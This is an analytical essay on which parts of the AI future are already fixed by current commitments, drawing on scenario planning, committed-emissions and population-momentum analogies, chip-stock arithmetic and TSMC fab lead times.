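# Which features of the AI future are already locked in by current commitments

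## What "locked in" means

People have already started chip factories, ordered power equipment, signed contracts, trained models and agreed to laws and treaties. These commitments fix some features of artificial intelligence (AI) over the next few years and leave many others open. It is hard to tell which are fixed, because a confident expectation can look like a settled fact.

Pierre Wack, an economist who had directed Royal Dutch/Shell's business environment division for ten years, illustrated the distinction with a river in *Scenarios* (1985). If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, he wrote, high water will reach Rishikesh, at the foot of the Himalayas, within two days. It will reach Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. A report of the rainfall and a map of the river are enough to predict this.

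Wack called this a predetermined element, an event that has already happened, "or that almost certainly will", but whose consequences have yet to unfold. The quoted clause allows forecasts as well as facts. Rain that will almost certainly fall has not fallen yet, so somebody has to defend the "almost certainly". Burt and Wright's *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* quotes the definition without that clause and attributes the way consequences unfold to "underlying systemic structures", which for the Ganges would be the river bed.

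Wack thought that the future always contains some predetermined elements, but seldom enough to support a single-line forecast. He wanted planners to study the remaining uncertainties just as hard. He also warned that errors in this work usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used to train the company's Claude models. People who relied on those estimates therefore generally started from figures that were too high, however sound their reasoning. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

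### From chip factory to released model

AI depends on a supply chain that begins with specialized chips. Companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon design the chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Three other firms make most of the fast memory that TSMC packages with each chip, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. The finished chips go into a data center, a group of buildings full of computers, cooling equipment and electrical gear. There a developer runs thousands of chips together for weeks or months in a training run, the computation that produces a model. The developer may then keep the model private, sell access to it, or release it with open weights, which means publishing its parameters for anyone to download and run. Compute is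 the computing power used in this process, and a frontier model is one at or near the best capability of its time.

Electricity limits how many chips a site can run, so the industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt, or 1,000 MW, would power about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and exceeds San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. A single AI chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead, so a gigawatt runs roughly 400,000 chips. Building a gigawatt site typically costs about $30 billion, and the sites in Epoch AI's 2025 data took, or are expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach that size.

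Those costs and building times refer to a site's total power. Some figures cover only IT power, the power available to the computers, which is lower because cooling and other overheads use part of the total. The cost per gigawatt of IT power is about $44 billion. Both measures describe capacity, and a site may draw less on any given day.

The comparison with the Ganges fails in one respect, because people move chips from the factory to the training run, whereas gravity carries water from Rishikesh to Allahabad. At every stage they can stop, wait or send the chips somewhere else, so a definition of "locked in" has to mention the people involved.

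### The four parts of a claim

An outcome is locked in if it will occur by a stated date, with a stated high probability, whatever the people still able to affect it can realistically do. Anyone who makes such a claim has to supply four things: the outcome, the date, the probability, and the people whose possible actions the outcome is supposed to survive. Let X be the outcome, T the date, p the required probability and A the set of actions realistically open to those people. The claim is then

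min over a in A of P(X by T | a) ≥ p

An outcome is locked in if it would still be at least p likely after the action in A that damages it most. Adding people to the list enlarges A, which can only make the claim harder to sustain. Applying the word "realistically" takes judgment. For example, a company could bulldoze a working data center that cost it $30 billion, but that is too unlikely to plan for.

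Changing any of the four parts can change the verdict. One claim that holds is that, with 95% probability, at least one data center in the world will have 500 MW of IT power on December 31, 2027, whatever any single company decides. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three sites already well above 500 MW: New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic share, at about 1,037 MW; xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824 MW. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and dividing even the smallest of the three by 1.4 gives 589 MW. No single company controls all three sites.

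If the outcome is raised to 2,000 MW, the claim fails for the end of 2027. Only one site that Epoch AI tracks has plans on that scale, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, and Epoch AI projects its completion for the second quarter of 2028. The claim becomes plausible if the date is moved to the end of 2028, though hardly at 95%, since Epoch AI lists a planned site once construction has begun and the project has a "significant chance" of completion. Someone who requires only 60% might accept it. Even at 60%, the claim holds only against people outside Microsoft, because it depends on a single campus whose plans Microsoft's own managers could change.

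Choosing a later date for a prediction can only raise the probability that something will have happened by then, but it can lower the probability that something will still be there. For example, it would be rash to put 95% on any of today's three largest sites still running AI computers in 2045.

In 1973, Wack's planners concluded that a disruption of oil supply was coming, and they named the only two developments that could delay it. One was the discovery of new reserves as large as the Middle East's in a place that could readily absorb the revenue. The other was for the consuming countries to seize the producers by political or military means. The planners ruled out both. A critic could dispute either judgment, whereas most claims of inevitability don't specify what could upset them.

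### Probable, predictable, irreversible

An outcome can be very probable without being locked in. Suppose a company is 95% likely to start a project that nobody else would take up. The project is not locked in, because its probability falls to zero if the company decides against it. Ordinary probability averages over what people are likely to do, but whether an outcome is locked in depends on its lowest probability across all the choices open to them.

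Predictability depends on the observer, who can often predict an event by knowing somebody's plans or habits. In the autumn of 2026, an observer who knew Anthropic's plans would have expected it to begin pretraining, the first stage of a training run, for its next model in November. The company postponed this until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (roughly, how far its behavior matches what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that no security or safety incident lay behind the decision. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in a September essay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The November start was predictable,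 but it still depended on one company's choice. Things can also be settled without being predictable. For example, the amount of compute behind the 2026 Claude models was already settled and known inside Anthropic while outsiders were still overestimating it.

An event is irreversible if people cannot undo it afterward, but it may still be avoidable beforehand. Once strangers have copied a model's open weights, the developer cannot recall every copy, but it can cancel the release at any time before publication, so the release is irreversible without being locked in. A data center due to open next week is locked in but reversible, because it will almost certainly open and its owner can close it a year later.

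A continuing trend is a pattern in past data. It may result from a commitment, or from a decision that people have made again each year and could change next year. "Value lock-in" is a separate subject. The phrase comes from writing about the long-term future and refers to institutions or values that persist for very long periods.

### Floors, ceilings and partial answers

Commitments seldom fix every aspect of an event. Shell's planners were sure of the disruption but admitted they did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the various players would react. Claims about AI are often similar. They may settle whether something will happen but not when, by whom or in what form. In November 2025 Epoch AI named five data centers likely to pass 1 GW of total power during 2026. With five candidates spread across several companies, predicting that at least one would pass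 the mark was much safer than predicting which would be first. Expected dates can also change. Epoch AI then expected Microsoft's Fairwater to be fully operational by September 2027, and although Microsoft may well still finish the campus, a year later the projection had moved to the second quarter of 2028.

Quantities need a pair of numbers. A floor is the least that will exist by a date, given what people have already built or have firmly under way. A ceiling is the most that can exist by that date, given the lead time of new supply, meaning the time between deciding to build something and having it in working use. (A committed quantity, the amount that would exist if nobody took any new decision to build or to cancel, is a related idea.)

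Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run all at once. Allowing for some breakage, those chips set a minimum for the number of chips in the world in 2027. They don't guarantee a matching amount of computing, because chips without electricity sit unused.

Construction times put a ceiling on how many gigawatt sites can exist by a given date. If the shortest construction time in Epoch AI's 2025 data is a fair guide, a site that breaks ground in December 2026 will not reach a gigawatt before December 2027, so any estimate for that month can leave it out. Ceilings deserve some suspicion because they depend on someone's opinion of how fast others can build. A note in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that xAI was told its first Colossus cluster would take two years and reportedly built it in 122 days.

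### Three test cases

That a chip already installed and running in December 2026 will still exist and work a year later is one of the safest predictions in the field. Rivals can do little about it, and the owner, having paid for it, has every reason to keep it running. It is less certain that the chip will still be used to train frontier models. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Nobody knows exactly how long the hardware will be worth running, and its lifespan affects its yearly cost. Epoch AI puts that cost at $8.5 billion for a typical 1 GW data center, but at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The existence of the computing power is therefore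 locked in for a year or two, but its use is not, because the owner can switch the chip from training models to answering users' questions, or rent it to a competitor, in an afternoon.

When governments sign a treaty, they normally settle its wording. Many treaties must also be ratified, which is the step by which a state formally agrees to be bound, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. Where a treaty requires ratification, whether it ever binds a particular state depends on a further decision by that state's legislators and ministers. Until they ratify it, we can't call it locked in that the treaty will bind the state, because that claim would have to hold whatever they decide.

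Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grew about fivefold a year. Five years at that rate multiplies compute by 3,125, but this doesn't lock in growth for a sixth year. That would require commitments such as chips on order or half-finished buildings, which can support growth only up to their own completion dates.

Some AI trends have slowed and others have sped up. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. Training compute may not be following its trend of fivefold growth a year either. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the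 trend implies 2.5 × 10²⁷ a year later. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than a twenty-fifth of that. These are most of the models of one company, so the industry's trend may still hold, but a developer can evidently compete at the frontier with far less compute than the trend implies.

Some of the people who produce these curves are now discussing whether to slow the progress they show. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly pretrained model can compress text. Companies would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which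 publishes the company's own loss curve and discusses the drawbacks of basing limits on loss. A forecaster may still be right to expect compute and capability to keep climbing, but that is a claim about probability, and it depends on what a handful of companies choose to do.

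## What follows if no new decisions are taken

One way to separate a commitment from a trend is to imagine that people stop making new decisions and work out what would still happen. Climate scientists have done this for power plants and vehicles, and demographers have done something similar for populations. The same calculation works for AI chips.

### Power plants that already exist

In 2010 Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's fossil-fuel equipment would emit over the rest of its working life if nobody built any more. They arrived at roughly 500 billion tonnes and called these emissions "committed". *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) repeated the estimate for the equipment that existed at the end of 2018, using more detailed records.

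For power plants, they subtracted each generating unit's age from an assumed lifetime of 40 years and multiplied the remaining years by the unit's annual emissions at normal levels of use. A ten-year-old unit emitting 3 million tonnes a year would count for 90 million tonnes. They spread the retirement of units already past 40 over the next five years and assumed cars would last 15 years. The total came to 658 gigatonnes, more than the 420 to 580 gigatonnes the world could still emit with a 50 to 66% chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C.

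The total depends heavily on how long owners keep the equipment and how hard they run it. It falls to 226 gigatonnes if power plants and factories last 20 years and run at 20% of capacity, and rises to 1,479 if they last 60 years and run at 80%. Tong and colleagues thought the lifetime in the low case was probably too short for owners to recover their investment. At normal levels of use, every extra five years of life adds about 70 to 100 gigatonnes.

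The coal units that had already retired lasted 35.9 years on average and the gas units 37.1, so a 40-year lifetime may be slightly too long. But those averages probably understate how long plants last, because they leave out the old plants still running.

Future emissions from existing equipment depend on how long it will keep running as well as how much it emits each year. Industry and road transport each emitted about 6 gigatonnes in 2018, almost the same amount. But industrial equipment committed the world to 162 gigatonnes of future emissions and all of transport to only 64, because vehicles last about a third as long. China's coal plants were 11 years old on average and America's nearly 40, which helps explain why China accounted for 270 gigatonnes of the total and the United States for 57.

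### Children already born

Age is also why a population can keep growing after its birth rate has fallen. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself, about 2.1 births per woman where few children die. A country that has had high fertility for decades has many girls and young women. Even if their fertility is only at replacement level, they will have far more children than there are old people dying.

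The demographer Nathan Keyfitz, building on work by Paul Vincent in 1945, named this "population momentum" in 1971. *Population Momentum Across the Demographic Transition*, by Blue and Espenshade, defines it by projecting a population forward until it stops changing, assuming that fertility moves to replacement at once, death rates stay at today's level and there is no net migration. Momentum is the population's final size divided by its present size. Keyfitz found a ratio of about 1.6 for conditions typical of developing countries at the time, so such a country would grow by about 60% after the average family had shrunk to replacement size.

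John Bongaarts calculated in the 1990s that momentum would account for about half of the developing world's projected population growth in the twenty-first century, as Blue and Espenshade report. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100* estimates that deaths overtake births about 30 years after a country's fertility falls below 2.1.

The climate scientists Davis, Caldeira and Matthews assumed that nobody would build another power plant, whereas Keyfitz assumed that people would keep having children, but fewer of them. A projection for chips can likewise assume either that deliveries stop or that they continue without growing. The two assumptions give very different results, and people who talk about "existing momentum" in AI often don't say which one they mean.

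### Counting chips

Committed compute assumes no new orders and no cancellations. It has two parts, the chips already installed and the chips on order:

C(t) = S(t) + q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + qₙcₙ

Here C(t) is committed compute at date t, S(t) is the computing power of today's installed chips that will still be working then, and n is the number of orders due by then. For each order, q is the computing power ordered and c is the completion rate, the share of such orders that suppliers deliver and owners put into use by t. Completion rates vary greatly with how far along a project is. Including them relaxes the "no cancellations" rule a little, because they allow for the usual number of failed or abandoned projects.

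Chips differ in power, so comparing quantities requires a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter, but twice the computing power.

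Suppose a company has chips equivalent to 1 million H100s, and 950,000 of those will still work in a year. It has ordered another 400,000 for a finished building, with a completion rate of 90%, and 300,000 for a site that has no power yet, with a completion rate of 50%. (These numbers are invented.) Its committed compute in a year is 950,000 + 360,000 + 150,000, or 1.46 million H100-equivalents.

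That figure is an average and may not be a floor. If the unpowered site is a single project that will either open on time or never open, the company will end up with about 1.31 million or about 1.61 million. A floor that holds with 95% confidence would have to exclude the site. Adding up many companies' orders reduces some of this risk, but not the risk that a recession or a collapse in AI revenue leads many of them to cancel at once.

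Something similar happened with proposed coal plants. Two studies using 2016 data estimated their committed emissions at about 150 and 210 gigatonnes. Two years later, after substantial cancellations, Tong and colleagues found about 100. Even then, they listed the emissions from all proposed power plants separately from the 658 gigatonnes, as a further 188 gigatonnes "if built", and chip orders deserve the same caution.

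### If chip sales stopped growing

Nobody publishes a complete list of AI chip orders, so the full formula is hard to apply worldwide. But the growth rate of sales is enough to calculate how much of the trend would continue if sales stayed level.

Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales, measured in computing power, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in large numbers. It may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found no statistically significant evidence that it has, and any slowdown could be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

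Let s be today's rate of sales, in computing power per year, and suppose that sales have always grown 2.5-fold a year. Adding up all past sales gives the total stock:

K = s / ln(2.5) ≈ 1.09 s

All the AI computing power ever sold equals about 1.09 years of sales at today's rate. Sixty percent of it is less than a year old, and about 94% is less than three years old.

If sales stay at s, the stock grows by s every year. After t years it will be 1 + t × ln(2.5) times its present size, or about 1.9 times after one year and 2.8 times after two. On the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, it would be 2.5 times its present size after one year and 6.25 times after two. Level sales would therefore supply about 61% of the computing power that the trend adds in the first year but only 35% of what it adds over two years, and sales would have to grow to supply the rest.

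If existing orders are just enough to keep sales level, all of that growth depends on new decisions. If customers have already ordered more than that, part of the growth is already committed. If the orders run out after a year, even level sales in the second year depend on new ones. Chip factories take so long to expand that buyers have to order well ahead, so sales for the next few quarters are probably mostly committed, but the second year is much less certain.

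The example also assumes that growth has always been steady, which is false, but the error is small. Accounting for the faster growth in 2023 would lower the stock from 1.09 to about 1.05 years of sales. Other estimates roughly agree with the model. Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which would make two-thirds of it less than a year old at the end of that year. A later estimate, from November 2026, is that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies that 62% of it was less than a year old.

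The assumed growth rate affects the trend more than the committed part. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate still held, the trend would multiply the stock by 10.9 over two years instead of 6.25, while level sales would multiply it by 3.4 instead of 2.8. A forecaster unsure of the growth rate can therefore be more confident about the effect of level sales than about the trend.

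The sales figures are uncertain. Epoch AI infers the number of Nvidia chips sold from the company's revenue and chip prices. Its 90% range for H100s and closely related H200s sold in the last quarter of 2024 runs from about 580,000 to 797,000. Fewer chips are running than have been sold, because some are still waiting for a building or for electricity.

### How long chips last

So far the example has assumed that chips never retire. Evidence on how long they last is thin, partly because so few of them are old. Epoch AI's cost estimates use a range of three to seven years. Developers train frontier models on a chip design for about four years, but this doesn't show how long the chips last, because they can then be used for other work.

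Contracts suggest that three years is on the short side. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term agreements, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that chips stay in the company's fleet for "multiple years". But a rental contract shows how long a customer expects to pay for a chip, which may differ from how long the chip will run.

Three and six years are reasonable retirement ages to test. The table shows the chip stock as a multiple of today's, assuming every chip retires at exactly the stated age.

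| | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years | Chips never retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level sales, after 1 year | 1.88 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Level sales, after 2 years | 2.60 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| Level sales, after 3 years | 2.94 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| No deliveries, after 1 year | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No deliveries, after 2 years | 0.64 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| No deliveries, after 3 years | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

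If sales stay level, chip lifetimes hardly affect the world's total computing power for the first two years. Few chips are old enough to retire, and new chips add far more than retirements remove. For example, according to Epoch AI's records, Nvidia sold about 700,000 A100s, its leading AI chip before the H100, in 2022. Together they had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, roughly a ninth of what Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026, so losing all of them would barely change the world total.

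From the third year on, growth depends heavily on how long chips last. If they last three years, level sales can never support a stock larger than three years' worth of sales, and growth stops at about 2.9 times today's stock. If they last six years, the stock grows to 5.5 times today's. Keyfitz's populations level off for the same reason. A steady number of births can sustain only a limited population, and its size depends on how long people live.

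Chip lifetimes matter more for the total computing that today's chips have yet to do, which is the closest equivalent to committed emissions. If the chips run at a steady rate and last three years, their remaining work equals what today's whole stock does in 2.1 years. If they last six years, it equals what the stock does in 4.9 years. The longer lifetime therefore more than doubles the remaining work, although it hardly changes how much compute will exist in December 2028.

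Retirement is also usually a choice. Tong and colleagues point out that a power plant's life depends on what competing technologies cost, and the same is true of chips. Owners who are short of electricity might scrap a working chip for one that does more with the same power, but if they are short of chips they will keep old ones running. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. While that lasts, a three-year lifespan looks too pessimistic for most chips.

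Replacing old chips with new ones can also change what a given amount of compute can do. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents misses that extra growth.

### Is the count a forecast?

Chip orders will almost certainly not stop tomorrow, or even stay level for three years, so readers may fairly ask why they should care about a future that assumes either.

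The researchers who make these estimates agree that this future is unlikely. Tong and colleagues write that their constraints "are not intended to be realistic" and serve to isolate the effect of existing infrastructure. The 2010 estimate would have been a poor forecast. Committed emissions were roughly 500 gigatonnes then, and eight years of burning fuel should have reduced that figure considerably, but by 2018 it had risen to 658. Better data may explain some of the increase, but people had also built many new power plants, especially in China and India.

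The actual total can also fall below the count. Keyfitz's assumption of replacement fertility looked cautious in 1971, when fertility in many countries was far above that level. Since then, nearly every country that has reached low fertility and low mortality has fallen below replacement, and Blue and Espenshade noted in 2011 that every country in East Asia had done so. Such a population can end up smaller than momentum alone would predict. Chip sales could also shrink, which would make the level-sales figures too high.

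Another problem with the phrase "no new decisions" is that existing equipment keeps running only if its owner keeps paying for it, whether for a power plant's fuel or a chip's electricity. The count treats these payments as automatic and building a new plant as a decision, although the owner could stop either. This is usually reasonable, because an owner who has already paid for a chip needs only enough revenue to cover its running costs, whereas a new chip must also earn back its purchase price. But if the price of AI services collapsed, owners might switch chips off, and S(t) would then overstate the compute in use.

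The count is still useful because it divides a trend into parts. Someone who predicts a 6.25-fold increase in two years is relying on existing chips for the first 1.0, on continued sales at today's rate for the next 1.8 and on growing sales for the remaining 3.4. Critics can then argue about each part separately. They can doubt that sales will keep growing without doubting the 1.0, and the chips already installed are no evidence for the 3.4.

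The count can also reveal a change of direction early. China's committed emissions fell by 7% between 2014 and 2018 as the country built less, even though its young plants had decades left to run. A stall in chip investment would likewise show up in orders before it showed up in the installed stock. If sales stopped growing today, the stock would still almost double in the next year, which would look much like a boom.

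## Chip factories and the limits set by lead times

Chip factories take years to build, which limits the supply of chips no matter how many are ordered. If a new factory takes at least two years, one not started by December 2026 cannot produce anything before December 2028, whatever customers offer to pay.

Companies can also add supply in quicker ways, each with its own lead time. The most capacity that can exist at date T is today's capacity plus whatever companies start adding through each method by T − L, where L is that method's shortest lead time. Companies can start a six-month method as late as six months before T, so leaving it out makes the estimated maximum too low.

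### From bare land to working chips

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometers (nm). The number no longer matches the size of any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes all the main families of AI chips moving to TSMC's 3nm process in 2026, so the supply of 3nm wafers matters most for 2027.

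C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in April that a new fab typically takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts" (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about Terafab, a rival factory planned by Elon Musk, so he had a motive to make the job sound hard. But TSMC was no faster with its own 2nm process. It launched its two main 2nm fabs in 2022, according to TrendForce (2025), and started volume production in the last quarter of 2025.

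The work begins with land and permits, which can take from a few months to several years. American federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to a September 2025 essay by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho for Epoch AI. The Taiwanese city of Tainan had prepared a site in advance, so when TSMC's construction team visited the mayor in late 2025, the city could hand over the land within three months, according to 蔡 (2026), in *台積電宣布台南再建3奈米廠 南市府承諾加速行政程序、完善產業配套*. The city and TSMC signed a contract in June 2026, and TSMC has since started building a 2nm fab there.

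A chip factory, or fab, needs a clean room, a hall almost free of dust, before any equipment can go in. Between 2010 and 2020, American fabs took about 2.5 years to build. In March 2026, a shortage of clean-room space was the main obstacle to making more 3nm wafers, and Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for another two years.

The company orders its tools while the building goes up, so the two waits overlap. Edelman and Ho put the wait for ASML's lithography machines, which print the circuits, at 12 to 18 months. Brokers put the wait for chipmaking equipment generally at about 12 months, according to notes summarized in 中财网's *台积电设备采购翻倍 AI扩产加速传导至设备链* (2026).

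Installing a fab's equipment can take from a few months to more than a year. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026, was installing equipment in October and plans to start production in the third quarter of 2027. It hopes to go faster in Tainan, where the analyst newsletter Global Semi Research expects equipment to enter the next 3nm building in the first quarter of 2027 and production to start late in the second quarter at the earliest.

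During the ramp, engineers reduce the number of defective chips and bring the machines up to full output. The one to two years Wei gives for this may be shrinking a little. TSMC has used AI to compare and adjust machine settings, which cut the time from installing a new tool to high-volume production by more than 20%, according to *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026).

A finished processor still needs advanced packaging, which mounts it beside its memory on a shared base. TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips is CoWoS. If tools take a year to arrive, a new packaging line in an existing building probably takes a little over a year to set up. TSMC has saved time by converting a former LCD factory, which Shilov expected to process more than 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026.

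The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Its makers are short of clean rooms too, so a new HBM plant probably takes about as long to build as any other fab, two to three years. They can also switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area for the same amount of data. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. The freed wafers would make only enough HBM to meet about 20 to 27% of that demand.

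An AI chip needs a processor, packaging and memory, and whichever is scarcest limits how many chips can be made. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming easier to get. But in July, Wei told analysts on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so scarce it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competing packaging from Intel because it would let customers use more of TSMC's wafers.

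### When the clock starts

Two of TSMC's announcements seem to break Wei's rule. On October 15, 2026, the company said it would build another 3nm fab in Tainan and start production there in the first half of 2028, 14 to 21 months later (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026). In April, it had announced a different 3nm fab in Tainan that would start production in the first half of 2027, 8 to 15 months later.

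Companies often do a lot of work before they announce a fab. Both of these fabs are in a city where TSMC has already completed 20 plants and has suppliers, trained staff and a cooperative local government. Wei's figure of two to three years may still be right when counted from the first work on the site. In July he also gave a figure of five to seven years for developing a new process such as A14 (the generation after 2nm), building the capacity and ramping it up.

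Edelman and Ho wrote in a note to their essay that lead times were tricky to define. They started counting when investors could credibly signal that they would pay for a fab, and stopped somewhere between its first chips and full production.

Each possible site's progress and the time its remaining steps will take are a better basis for a ceiling than its announcement date, because a company can announce a fab late. The ceiling for 2028 should therefore include sites that have land, permits or an empty building but no announced opening date. For example, TSMC is building the shells of its third and fourth Arizona fabs and could finish them sooner than a fab that starts from bare ground.

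The end of the count also matters, because fabs that open in 2027 will contribute mostly to the supply of 2028 and 2029. Global Semi Research expects the Tainan fab opening in 2027 to make 25,000 wafers a month at full capacity. If its output rose steadily from zero on July 1, 2027, and reached that level a year later, it would make 37,500 wafers in 2027, an eighth of a full year's output. If the increase took two years, it would make half as many in 2027.

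### More chips without a new fab

TSMC's 3nm capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 180,000 by the end of 2026, according to plans reported by 정 (2026) in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*. That is an increase of 38 to 50%. None of the new 3nm fabs that TSMC listed in April opens before 2027, so most of the increase will probably come from buildings it already had. An estimate of maximum 2026 capacity based only on new fabs would have been much too low.

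One method is to convert 5nm equipment to 3nm. The two processes share many tools, and TSMC has made its equipment in Tainan more interchangeable so that it can move production between them. But conversion reduces 5nm capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of 5nm, so some of the extra 3nm wafers for AI replace 5nm wafers that would also have been used for AI.

TSMC can also give AI companies wafers that would have gone into phones. Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the 3nm wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin chips, if enough packaging and memory were available. They expected AI's share of 3nm output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027.

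Those shares and the reported capacity give a rough estimate for 2027. Average 3nm capacity would be about 1.33 times its 2026 level, and AI's larger share would multiply its wafers by another 1.43, so AI would get about 1.9 times as many 3nm wafers. More than half of that growth comes from taking wafers away from other customers, which can't continue for long because raising AI's share from 86% to 100% would add only another 16%.

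### The equipment forecast that nearly doubled

TSMC regularly estimates how much equipment it will need to buy. In September its deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said that by July the estimate had reached 1.9 times the company's late-2025 projection, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. If TSMC's own planners can be wrong by that much, outsiders should be cautious about predicting how many fabs the company will equip.

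TSMC's spending rose much less. The company began 2026 with a capital budget of $52–56 billion and raised it in July to $60–64 billion, about 15% more at the midpoint. Wei said part of the increase reflected higher equipment prices. In October the company kept the budget unchanged but raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

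Timing may partly explain the gap between 90% more equipment and 15% more money. Tools take about a year to arrive, so those ordered in July 2026 would come in the middle of 2027 and then need installing. They can add little to chip supply in 2027 but a good deal in 2028. A ceiling on 2028 chip supply calculated in December 2025 would already be out of date, because TSMC still had time to order more tools.

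Forecasts of packaging capacity have also changed. After half of 2026 had passed, the brokerage Mizuho raised its estimate of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for the year from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion. Later in the same call, Wei mentioned a shortage of testing machines. In September, Hou also cited difficulty finding enough skilled construction workers, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*. By then TSMC was building or expanding 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, up from four or five at a time in the past.

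### Do longer lead times slow AI down?

Edelman and Ho argued that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because each increase in scale takes longer to deliver than the last. A company can rent a few hundred chips immediately, but one that needs millions may have to wait for data centers, power plants and eventually fabs to be built. They estimated how long each step takes and how much a single AI company would have to invest before that step became the main constraint.

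| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

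They concluded from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Investors would pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, wait to see the revenue from the resulting products, and then decide again. Longer lead times would make each of those rounds slower.

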